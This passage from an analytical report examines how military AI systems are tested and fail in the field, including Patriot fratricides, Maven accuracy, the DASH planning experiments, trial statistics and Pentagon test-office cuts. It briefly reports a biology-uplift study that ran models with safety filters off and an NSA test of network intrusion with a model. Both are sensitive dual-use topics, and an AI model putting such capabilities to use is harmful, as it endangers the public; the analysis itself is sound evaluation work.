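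Users also behave differently in the field. During a trial, they know someone is watching and have time to check the system's output. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people wrongly flagged, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. If the account is right, a trial that gave reviewers ten minutes per name would have greatly overstated how many errors they would catch in the war.

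Users also find new uses for a system. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that no evaluation can cover every tactical use of a language model, so the specialists who use one have to check its quality as they go. It is reasonable to expect this of a planner with an hour to spare, but not of someone under fire.

An adversary causes the worst kind of shift, because he looks for conditions in which the system fails. Suppose the detector misses 40% of launchers under one type of camouflage net, and one launcher in 20 in the test images has such a net. Launchers missed under these nets would account for only two percentage points of the overall miss rate. Once the enemy learns that the nets work, he will put one over every launcher, and the detector will miss 40% of them.

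Even a military exercise may not test a tactic against an opponent. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes an American soldier in a Pacific exercise who paired a reconnaissance drone with a small piloted drone to find targets. The tactic worked, but nobody was trying to stop it. When deployments are quick, forces have little time to test such tactics against jamming or false signals.

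### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot battery's software let through an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran (CNAS, 2026). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistakenly fired on friendly aircraft.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied what had happened and judged the missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the ninth probably succeeded. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

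But the Patriot batteries also fired on two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

The task force found three main shortcomings. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Batteries were poorly connected to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters, so a crew could be very isolated. The Patriot also operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

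That last arrangement makes sense under heavy missile attack, when crews have little time and most fast incoming objects are hostile. In the Iraq war, however, enemy missiles were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, which the task force put at roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. As with the launcher detector, even a small error rate was a serious problem because targets were so rare. With about 60 batteries monitoring the sky, there may have been millions of occasions on which one could misjudge a friendly aircraft.

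Two firings in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. To show before the war that the rate was no higher than that, testers would have needed about 61,000 flights without a mistake, which is more than the coalition flew in the whole war and more than any test range could have managed. But an air planner could have told the Army beforehand that friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber Iraqi missiles, and someone could then have asked whether crews should trust an automatic system in those conditions.

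The fault in the identification system had already shown up in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. These test results held in the field, but the armed forces had ignored them. More realistic testing would not have helped unless somebody had acted on the results.

### Project Maven away from the desert

Project Maven's object-recognition software went to the Middle East in December 2017, after six months of development. It searched video from small drones for people, vehicles and types of building. A week after combat trials began, it identified them with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One.

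In the most recent public test figures, reported in 2024 from evaluations with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The training data reportedly emphasised deserts, and the success rate dropped in other terrain.

We can't conclude that Maven got worse between 2017 and 2024, because the evaluations probably used different sensors, objects and scoring rules, and "accuracy" can mean several things, as with the launcher detector. The terrain problem matters more, because it isn't visible in an overall figure. If half the images showed desert, 60% overall could mean 80% in desert and 40% elsewhere. A commander in northern Europe would need to know the 40% figure.

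The comparison with analysts makes the 60% easier to interpret. Maven's team judged updates this way. The National Academies found that users accepted each new model mainly because they agreed with the developers that it performed adequately under operational conditions, compared with what they had achieved without AI. This is a practical standard for a tool that helps analysts, but only if the analysts and the model are tested on the same terrain, since analysts who have spent years looking at deserts may also do worse over forest.

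### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether a model with high benchmark scores could help people in practice. Leading language models had outperformed experts on written questions about laboratory biology. Amazon's study had examined attack plans only on paper, but in this one, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

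The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Everyone worked alone, without instruction, in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

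| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the core sequence | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell growing alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) forecast that the models would more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference.

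The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its margin of error runs from about a quarter as many successes with the models as without them to 2.6 times as many. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, though the researchers decided on some of these analyses after the trial. Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range includes no benefit.

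They attribute the gap mostly to the user. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. People who used them more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing someone do it. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what newer models could do for people with more practice using them.

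The forecasts also give test planners reason for caution. Expert advice and pilot tests had suggested that growing cells would be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants managed without one. The other two core tasks were much harder than expected. Experts are still the best people to ask which conditions will cause trouble, but someone should check their answers with a small trial.

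### Planning tools that improved

Cases in which good test results held in the field are harder to find, partly because nobody holds an inquiry into a system that works. The US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments are fairly close to such a case. Teams built AI tools that proposed courses of action (plans for using a given set of aircraft and weapons) and compared the tools with military staff.

In the second experiment, AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general saying that some of the AI plans wouldn't work. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, so only someone who knew sensors would likely catch them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*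 reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be right, because human plans contain errors too.

The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and the general expected later versions to make fewer mistakes. The Air Force found that a single change to one tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. In the third experiment, in September, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

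So the expected improvement did appear, on new problems and with Canadian and British operators taking part. But it carried over from one experiment to another, not to a war. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the colonel in charge gave several reasons for caution:

- He had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, including the rescue of a drifting warship, and put them under time pressure.
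- The experiment used unclassified approximations of real performance data, which were unfamiliar to the staff.
- The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing documents so that its software could read them.
- None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The simulation also couldn't fully include the weather, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. The earlier mistakes had included the wrong sensor for the weather, so the third experiment was a poor check on whether the developers had fixed them.

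The 97% is also the best result among seven teams. If seven equally good tools were given the same test, one would score highest by luck and would probably score lower the next time. A fairer trial would compare that one tool, using raw classified data and real forecasts, with experienced planners working on problems they know. If the tool still beat them, the Air Force would have good evidence that the result holds outside the laboratory.

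### How many trials are enough

Suppose the Army wants to send the driverless depot trucks to supply units in the field. Testers push a dummy into a truck's path 30 times, and the truck stops every time. It could still be unsafe, because a truck that failed to stop one time in 50 would pass all 30 trials more often than not.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95% confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

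(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 trials, p is 9.5%, so the test result is consistent with a truck that never fails and with one that fails nearly one time in ten. The table lists p for other numbers of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 300,000 | 0.001% |

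If no trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. If the truck fails once, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to show a failure rate below 1%. They should plan for the extra trials before testing begins, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good is more likely to pass the truck by chance.

The last row applies to the depot, where the trucks are allowed to miss at most one person in 100,000. At 50,000 encounters per working year, the 300,000 encounters needed would take six years. Live trials alone can't provide that much evidence in time, which is a strong argument for fences, low speeds and a second way of detecting people.

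The calculation also assumes that each trial is a separate draw from the conditions the truck will face. Driving past the same dummy at the same corner 299 times is closer to repeating one trial than to running 299 separate ones. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, replaying the same recorded image to it any number of times counts as exactly one trial. Deciding how different two trials must be to count separately takes knowledge of the roads as well as statistics.

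### Which conditions deserve the trials

In the field, the trucks will face four kinds of terrain (paved road, gravel track, open ground and forest), three kinds of weather (clear, rain and dust) and two kinds of light (day and night). That makes 24 combinations. If the testers spread 299 trials evenly, each combination gets about 12. Even if the trucks never fail, a failure rate of up to 22% remains plausible in any one combination. To bring that upper limit below 1% for every combination, the testers would need 7,176 trials without a failure.

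Spreading trials evenly across conditions can also give the wrong average failure rate. Suppose the truck misses one person in ten on gravel tracks in dust at night, and nobody anywhere else. Its average failure rate across all 24 combinations is about 0.4%, which meets a 1% requirement. But if half of the encounters in the field happen in the dangerous combination, the truck will fail 5% of the time. There is also a 28% chance that all 12 trials in that combination will succeed.

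A sergeant who has run supply convoys could improve this plan considerably. She might point out that convoys near the front move mainly at night, that these trucks are too wide for the forest tracks, and that trucks meet thick dust mostly when they follow another vehicle on gravel. Rain matters less than the testers assume, because units stop moving when the ground turns to mud. She would also know that soldiers guide vehicles into position on foot, walking backwards with dim red torches.

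Suppose this leaves five combinations that are either common or especially dangerous. If the testers ran 59 trials of each, 295 in all, and saw no failures, the highest plausible failure rate for each combination would be 5% instead of 22%, with no extra trials. A sensor specialist might then replace one of the five with driving at sunrise, when the low sun shines straight into the camera, a condition the original plan had no category for.

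The sergeant may be wrong, as the experts were about growing cells. Her experience may also come from the last war, in a country with few forests. The testers could keep a few dozen trials for randomly chosen combinations that she ruled out, and try many more in simulation. If the truck fails even once in any of these, they should find out why before sending it out. The Army should also record which combinations the testers left out, so that a commander ordered into forest knows the evidence doesn't cover it.

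How much testing is enough depends on more than arithmetic. The National Academies says the factors include urgency, the risks of acting and of not acting, and how far an update differs from the version already in use. At the 2022 workshop, testers suggested judging whether a system is good enough by comparing it with what units already have. An official there also urged testers to replace one big test at the end with smaller, more frequent ones in different places, and to accept that they can't test everything.

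### What an update does to the evidence

Suppose the trucks pass, and three months later the developers retrain the camera software that recognises people. The 295 trials tested the old version. Their evidence about the brakes and the laser scanner is still good, because those haven't changed, but the camera software may now fail in conditions where it used to succeed.

Testers can compare the two versions by replaying recorded encounters through both. If the outputs match in 2,995 randomly chosen encounters, testers can be 95% confident that the versions differ in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters of that kind. Nearly all of the evidence from testing the old version then applies to the new one under the same conditions. If the versions differ in 200 encounters, someone who knows the depots should review those 200 and decide whether the new software made them safer. A replay can't show how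 a driver behind will react if the truck now brakes later, so live trials are still useful.

Small edits to an AI system can have large effects. The AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* quotes Khlaaf, who attributes an incident in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler to an updated system prompt. A rule that required new tests only when the model itself changed would not have required any after that update. Test results can also become outdated when nobody changes the software.

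| Change | Evidence that still counts | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New edition of an ammunition manual | How soldiers phrase questions and check sources | Every question whose answer has changed |
| New system prompt for the document assistant | The questions, the agreed answers and the results of soldiers without the assistant | All automatic checks, then the dangerous questions with soldiers |
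| Retrained camera software in the trucks | Tests of the brakes and laser scanner | Recorded encounters, then live trials in the worst conditions |
| No change, but the trucks move to a snowy region | Tests in conditions that both regions share | Snow, ice and winter uniforms |

The National Academies' committee wanted a short operational test, which it called a "mini-OT", before each substantive update of a critical system. It said that people who tested the original version should run the test, and that developers, testers and users should agree beforehand how much testing an update needs. For the trucks, a mini-OT might mean two nights on gravel tracks with soldiers guiding vehicles on foot. The committee didn't define what makes an update substantive. The replay is one way to decide, since the developers can't know how large a change is until they have compared the two versions.

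Someone has to monitor the system in use between updates. The committee wanted vehicles and sensors to record their data in a form that developers can use for retraining, and testers to check each retrained model in both old and new conditions. At the workshop, CDAO staff described software that measures how far a new input is from everything in the training data. It could warn a truck's supervisor about unfamiliar camera images before the truck makes a mistake. The staff also hoped to build a test kit that fits in a suitcase, so that units could test a model where they use it.

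Monitoring needs enough checked cases, just as testing does. Suppose the launcher detector's miss rate rises from 5% to 10% after the enemy changes its camouflage. By the standard used for A/B tests, analysts would need to check about 430 known launchers from before the change and 430 from after it to detect the rise reliably. In a region with 100 launchers, that could take weeks. Analysts also have to find launchers that the detector missed, which means searching images without its help. An intelligence specialist who hears that the enemy has bought new camouflage nets could warn them much sooner.

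Units in the armed forces can already request emergency reprogramming of electronic warfare equipment when an enemy's signals change. The committee suggested learning from that and similar procedures when setting rules for urgent updates to AI models.

### Thirty days

The Pentagon wants to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time for this kind of testing. Kane and Chaudhry argue that shortening evaluation could even slow adoption, because operators stop using systems they don't trust. They want testers to compare the model's target recognition with that of human analysts on classified data, attack the model, and observe how carefully operators check its output when working at wartime speed. They want at least the attacks repeated for each new version.

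Kane and Chaudhry would also separate two approvals that are easy to confuse, security accreditation and capability evaluation. Accreditation establishes whether software would endanger the network it runs on. It can take 12 to 18 months, and they would speed it up with provisional approvals and continuous monitoring. They would not relax capability evaluation, which establishes whether the system does what the supplier claims. This seems right, because accreditation produces no evidence about whether a model can, for example, tell a tanker from a launcher.

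The argument for speed is that the old system was too slow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD’s AI Balancing Act* lists decades-old purchasing and oversight mechanisms among the things that hampered the Pentagon's early progress with AI. The National Academies warned that treating AI requirements like those for hardware would probably cause unnecessary delays. One speaker told the committee that an AI test was delayed because flight tests of the aircraft carrying the software were late. People can also die because of delays, as with the convoys that lacked an ambush warning.

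Benchmarks and expert forecasts gave little idea of how novices would do in a laboratory, and more written tests would not have changed that. Supporters of speed can also cite this evidence, but the researchers found this out through a randomised trial, not by releasing the models and waiting. Patriot crews did learn from using their system in the field, but three people died in the process.

Whether 30 days is enough depends mainly on how much work testers have done beforehand. If they already have recorded encounters, agreed answers and a human baseline, they could run an updated model on the encounters in a day, study the differences in a week and hold a short operational test in the remaining three weeks. Without these, a month would hardly be enough to write the questions. Kane and Chaudhry's criticism is strongest here, since they describe a department that relies on suppliers' benchmarks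 and cannot check them independently.

The deadline also doesn't need to be the same for every use. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* proposes approving models for specific uses instead of declaring them safe for government in general. Under this approach, which the January strategy would allow, a new model could draft travel memos within days of its release but couldn't be used in a targeting cell until it had passed a test there.

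### The 2026 campaign against Iran

American forces used AI targeting tools heavily against Iran in 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven.

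These numbers show, more convincingly than any exercise could have, that the system kept working under a heavy load. They also show that commanders were willing to rely on it. They are not evidence that it chose the right targets. Developers could make the launcher detector produce ten times as many alerts by lowering its threshold, but most of the extra alerts would be for fuel tankers.

The numbers also don't measure how carefully people checked. The journalist Katrina Manson, according to GZERO Media (2026), reports that language models raised the number of targets Maven can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding as a result. Five thousand a day is one every 17 seconds. At that rate, 100 reviewers on duty around the clock could still give each target 29 minutes of one person's attention, while 20 could give it less than six. Judging whether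 the human check was real requires knowing how many reviewers there were and how long they spent, and neither figure appears in these accounts.

An American strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry think the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. The strike is therefore not a proven failure of the model. But databases are part of a targeting system too, and a faster system can send an outdated record to a commander before anyone has time to question it.

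Kane and Chaudhry also write that nobody, inside or outside the programme, can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct during the campaign, though as outsiders they can hardly be sure what classified records contain. But the latest public accuracy figures are still those from 2024, for an earlier version in another setting. Neither those figures nor the number of strikes can show whether Maven was reliable over Iran.

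The Pentagon could still estimate how often the strikes hit the wrong kind of target. It could draw 300 of the 13,000 strikes at random and ask analysts who had no part in the campaign to establish what was at each site, using later images and reports from the ground. If 15 of the 300 had hit the wrong kind of target, the true rate would probably lie between 3% and 8%, or roughly 400 to 1,000 strikes. The analysts would then have to trace each error to the model, the database or the person who approved the strike. This review would not cover launchers that Maven never flagged.

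## Who should hold the expertise and do the testing

A review of the Iran strikes would need analysts who can see classified records and have no stake in the result, and few people meet both conditions. The same problem comes up before a system enters service, because the people who know it best have usually built it, bought it or come to depend on it.

The table compares five possible testers for a system such as the launcher detector.

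| Tester | What it knows best | What it can usually see | Its interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model works and where earlier versions failed | Model internals and training data, but little of military operations | Sales and reputation |
| Military user | The mission, and how people behave under pressure | Operations and classified data, but rarely the model's internals | Wants a tool that works, and wants it soon |
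| Independent test office | How to run trials, and how past weapons failed them | Classified data and trials, plus whatever the supplier's contract provides | Nothing to sell, but more to fear from a missed fault than from a delay |
| Civilian government institute | Models from many developers | Models before release, if developers agree, but few military operations | Needs developers' cooperation and the government's support |
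| Outside evaluator | Varies, but often statistics or AI | Whatever its customer allows | Wants to be hired again |

### Developers and users

A developer can find the cause of some faults that outsiders can only observe. If the detector misses launchers in snow, its developer can check whether the training data included any snowy images. But the developer profits from a good score and rarely sees what a unit does with the alerts.

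Developers may also worry about how the customer will react to bad news. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to allow military use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on keeping some limits. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk and moved to drop it as a supplier, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. Although the dispute was about permitted uses rather than test results, other companies could easily conclude that they may lose a contract if they tell the Pentagon what a model shouldn't do.

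Users bear the consequences of a system's errors, so they have more reason than the developer to want those errors found. They also learn from experience which outputs to double-check, as Scientific American describes in operators who spent months with Claude. Kahn, a researcher quoted there, worries that after switching to another model, people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones. Testers could ask experienced users to list the old model's faults, then look for different ones in the new model.

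But users can become attached to a tool. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that senior officials at the National Security Agency, which handles American signals intelligence, had argued that they needed Anthropic's Mythos model to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. Officials were also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. Hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies knows those networks well enough to run such tests. Yet an agency that has argued to keep a model would find it awkward to report that it performed badly.

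A system can also endanger people who don't operate it. Patriot crews had good reason to want software that reacted quickly to incoming missiles, but pilots flying overhead bore the risk that it would fire on them by mistake. Tests run only by Patriot crews could have left out the risk that mattered most to those pilots.

### A trial with 25 users

In early March 2026, three days after Hegseth's declaration, the Pentagon began comparing possible replacements for Claude. It recruited 25 "power users", people who already used its AI tools heavily, from five theatre commands. These users tried models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from the Maven Smart System.

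Everything public about the trial comes from one senior official, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. The official said the models responded differently to the same prompts and performed best when the prompts were adapted to each model. The official also said users had objected less than the Pentagon expected to trying alternatives to Claude. The official gave no metrics or rankings but said the department might publish its final evaluation.

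Five experienced people in each command could suggest realistic tasks and spot serious faults, so this is a sensible start. But they are too few to choose a model by vote. If two models were equally good and each user picked one at random, a split of at least 17 to 8 would occur about one time in nine. Preferences could also mislead, as when ChatGPT users liked the sycophantic update. And people who use AI all day may get good answers from a model that would confuse a less practiced user, such as a supply sergeant.

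The Pentagon could learn much more from the same people by scoring their work. If each of the 25 did 20 tasks with each model, specialists could grade 500 results per model without knowing which model was used. If those results were reasonably independent, they would be enough to distinguish a model that leads to the right decision 80% of the time from one that does so 87% of the time.

It could also publish its scoring rules, without revealing any secret prompts, so that readers can judge the criteria for themselves. The US Army War College described its grading criteria in an article on whether AI could pass its oral exam. Examiners judge how well a student integrates course concepts, thinks strategically and communicates, and a student needs at least a B on all three.

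### What happened to the operational test office

Congress created the operational test office because it did not trust the armed forces to report on their own weapons. It did so after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests, according to a 12 August letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, but the secretary can cut the office's staff.

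On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to go from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The cut in people was smaller because only 106 of the posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 posts, Military Times reported, and it still had 45 in January 2026.

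Some of the office's teams recovered more than others. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026), the cyber team had 10 posts before the order, 5 just after it and 9 by January. The land warfare team fell from 19 posts to 4, then recovered only to 5. Hegseth's reorganisation also abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO does not attribute the whole drop to the staff cuts, since some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled. In other cases the office decided a programme no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff still had a lot to oversee. By a crude count, the office had one civilian post for every two programmes before the order and one for nearly every four after the partial recovery.

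The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They described particular gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving an enemy's sensors. An officer without that background might approve a trial of the launcher detector in which nobody jams the drone's signal.

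The cuts caused other problems too. Stopping work on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and a shortage of secure rooms made it harder to oversee classified programmes. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly level with a two-star general, so lower-ranking officials now have to tell generals that their programmes have failed.

GAO found an increased risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this happening. Its main sources for this were the officers with the extra work, who had an obvious interest in getting their colleagues back. But an overstretched office could miss a fault and leave no record of it, so the lack of a confirmed case after one year isn't very reassuring.

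### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed down the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save over $300 million a year, out of an office budget that CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* put at roughly $377 million. In a speech that November he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning he would accept more disappointing purchases if troops got useful equipment sooner.

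This argument has some force, because the services' own agencies carry out the trials, so removing a layer of oversight doesn't cancel them, and a second review can cause delays that lead to deaths. But those agencies belong to the services that want the weapons. The Pentagon's case would also be stronger if it had shown which work was redundant, and according to the lawmakers' letter, it had provided no justification by May 2026. The problem seems wider than one office. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026) reports that the department shed 78,000 civilian employees in 2025 and, according to GAO, did not consistently analyse the effects.

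Robert Behler, who led the test office during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires of the office. Congress has since tried to protect it. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the office's budget request to be large enough for its work, including contracts with outside research centres. Lawmakers also asked for a report on the effects of the reorganisation, due within 60 days of another law taking effect, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026.

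The office's formal mandate doesn't cover the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route the Pentagon uses to prototype and field equipment. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route. Action officers feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

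Outsiders now have less evidence to judge any of this by. By 31 July 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website. According to Military Times, an official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable, but some of the reports had been public for years, and a foreign intelligence service has probably kept copies. Removing them mainly affects taxpayers, researchers and soldiers who want to know whether the Pentagon has fixed a fault.

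### Too few people who know both fields

Restoring all 126 posts would not by itself produce people who know both AI and testing. In *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*, Harper reported that Jon Elliott, then head of testing at the new CDAO, found such people very hard to recruit. Elliott said that test experts were already scarce and that both industry and the Pentagon wanted AI experts.

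GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department also couldn't fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that needed AI skills. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials at some federal agencies reported difficulty getting data scientists and other experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. Without such an expert, a buyer may have to take the supplier's word that a detector is 95% accurate, and may not know to ask what the figure means.

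The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, part of CDAO, is supposed to help projects make their systems safe and trustworthy. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. Military Times reported that officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while CDAO was being restructured. By April, 29 of the 64 actions in the department's responsible AI plan remained unfinished. A council for resolving shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

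The division's seven vacancies leave fewer people to explain how a project should carry out a principle such as continuous monitoring. They don't reduce the number of weapons testers, because the division doesn't test weapons. Project officials told GAO that more access to people who know the guidelines would help, according to KJZZ. The Pentagon agreed to address the division's staffing needs and to give the council a charter.

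The division's place in the organization also creates a conflict of interest. Soldier Systems (2026) carried an announcement from the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, which appears to be CDAO under a new name. The office's job is to get AI tools to troops "at speed and scale". Staff may hesitate to hold up a project when their own managers have to deliver it quickly.

Britain's senior officers for responsible AI, who reported publicly on their work in *Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025), are closer to the projects and probably know them better than a small central team could. But they also work for the organisations that want those projects to succeed.

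### When the guidance has to replace an expert

Good written guidance could make up for some of the missing people. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) checked whether the Pentagon's guidance on buying software is clear enough for AI. They invented an AI programme and a conventional software programme, then followed both through the planning stage. For each document or decision required of a programme office, they noted whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no help.

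The guidance worked fairly well for cyber security and for delivering software in small pieces. It gave weak advice or none on managing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it and dealing with declining performance. Supplementary documents fill some of these gaps, but an office has to know they exist. Lugo and Davis list about 20 documents that may apply. They recommend a branch of the software buying process specifically for AI, with these steps built into the documents that programmes already have to produce.

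Their list leaves out the 2024 manual on testing AI and its rule on retesting after changes, so they may overstate the gaps in testing. They also studied an invented programme, and a real office might get by with advice from colleagues. Still, a busy manager could easily overlook the manual, which would leave the programme about as badly off as if there were no manual.

### Civilian institutes and outside evaluators

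Civilian government institutes could take over some general testing from the armed forces. In August 2024, NIST announced agreements that gave its AI institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, jointly tested a model from each company.

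Early access lets testers report a fault while the developer can still fix it, and it saves each military service from repeating the same basic tests. But a general test before release can't show whether a sergeant will notice that an ammunition manual is obsolete. The 2024 agreements were also voluntary, and an institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access may soften its criticism.

An outside evaluator can bring expertise that the government lacks, though its independence depends on who pays. The Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit that produced *Trustworthy Autonomy*, supplied technical analysis to the operational test office and managed its test data. Hegseth's memo ended contractor support within seven days, and the institute's president told staff that it couldn't sustain its staffing without the money. The institute had no weapons to sell, but one customer could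 still stop its work within days. The test office also lost convenient access to its own test data, which is a good reason for the government to keep its own copy, as GAO suggested it might.

### Proposed remedies

The Pentagon could place its scarce AI testers in a shared team that programmes borrow. If each trial took three weeks, one team could run about 17 a year, and 22 teams could test all 378 reported uses annually. Many of those uses are harmless enough to need much less testing. The argument against sharing is that testers who move constantly between programmes never learn any of them well. The action officers complained of having to work outside their expertise, which can happen when too few people have to cover everything.

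CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) suggests sharing the tools instead. Testers and contractors would use common, validated simulators and models of enemy threats, and testers would also share case studies. This would avoid paying each programme to build its own version of the same simulated environment. However, a mistake in a shared simulator would affect every system tested in it, so somebody should still check it against live trials.

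Elliott proposed teaching AI specialists how the Pentagon tests and teaching its testers how neural networks work. Driving an ordinary truck 5,000 miles round a track is a good test of its reliability, but a self-driving truck could finish those miles without encountering a pedestrian. A tester can learn in a course why that test is inadequate for AI, but an AI engineer can't learn electronic warfare that way. Where a programme has to choose, training the testers therefore looks like the better choice, although companies may then hire them away.

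CNAS also wants operators to work alongside developers from early in a project, when changes are easier to make. An imagery analyst on the detector team could warn about fuel tankers on the first day. But her unit would have to do without her, perhaps when it needs her most. She would also learn what the developers intended each button to do, and might stop noticing what confuses a newcomer. She could therefore return to her unit after a few months, and someone else should score the final test.

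Contracts could help outside testers learn what they are testing. CNAS recommends requiring suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new safety or maintenance concerns, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI". Suppliers can reasonably object that detailed disclosure could expose trade secrets. Testers could inspect the most sensitive material on the supplier's premises without taking copies, but they would have less time to study it.

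Outside auditors could examine both the system and the developer's own tests. Critics can point out that an auditor chosen and paid by the supplier has an incentive to please the supplier, and that few audit firms know how a missile brigade moves. If the Pentagon pays instead, it can end the contract when it dislikes the findings. A multiyear contract with a fixed date for sending the results to Congress would make that harder. For the launcher detector, the auditor could plan the sample and keep the test images secret. Imagery analysts borrowed from a command that isn't buying the detector could then decide which vehicles are launchers.
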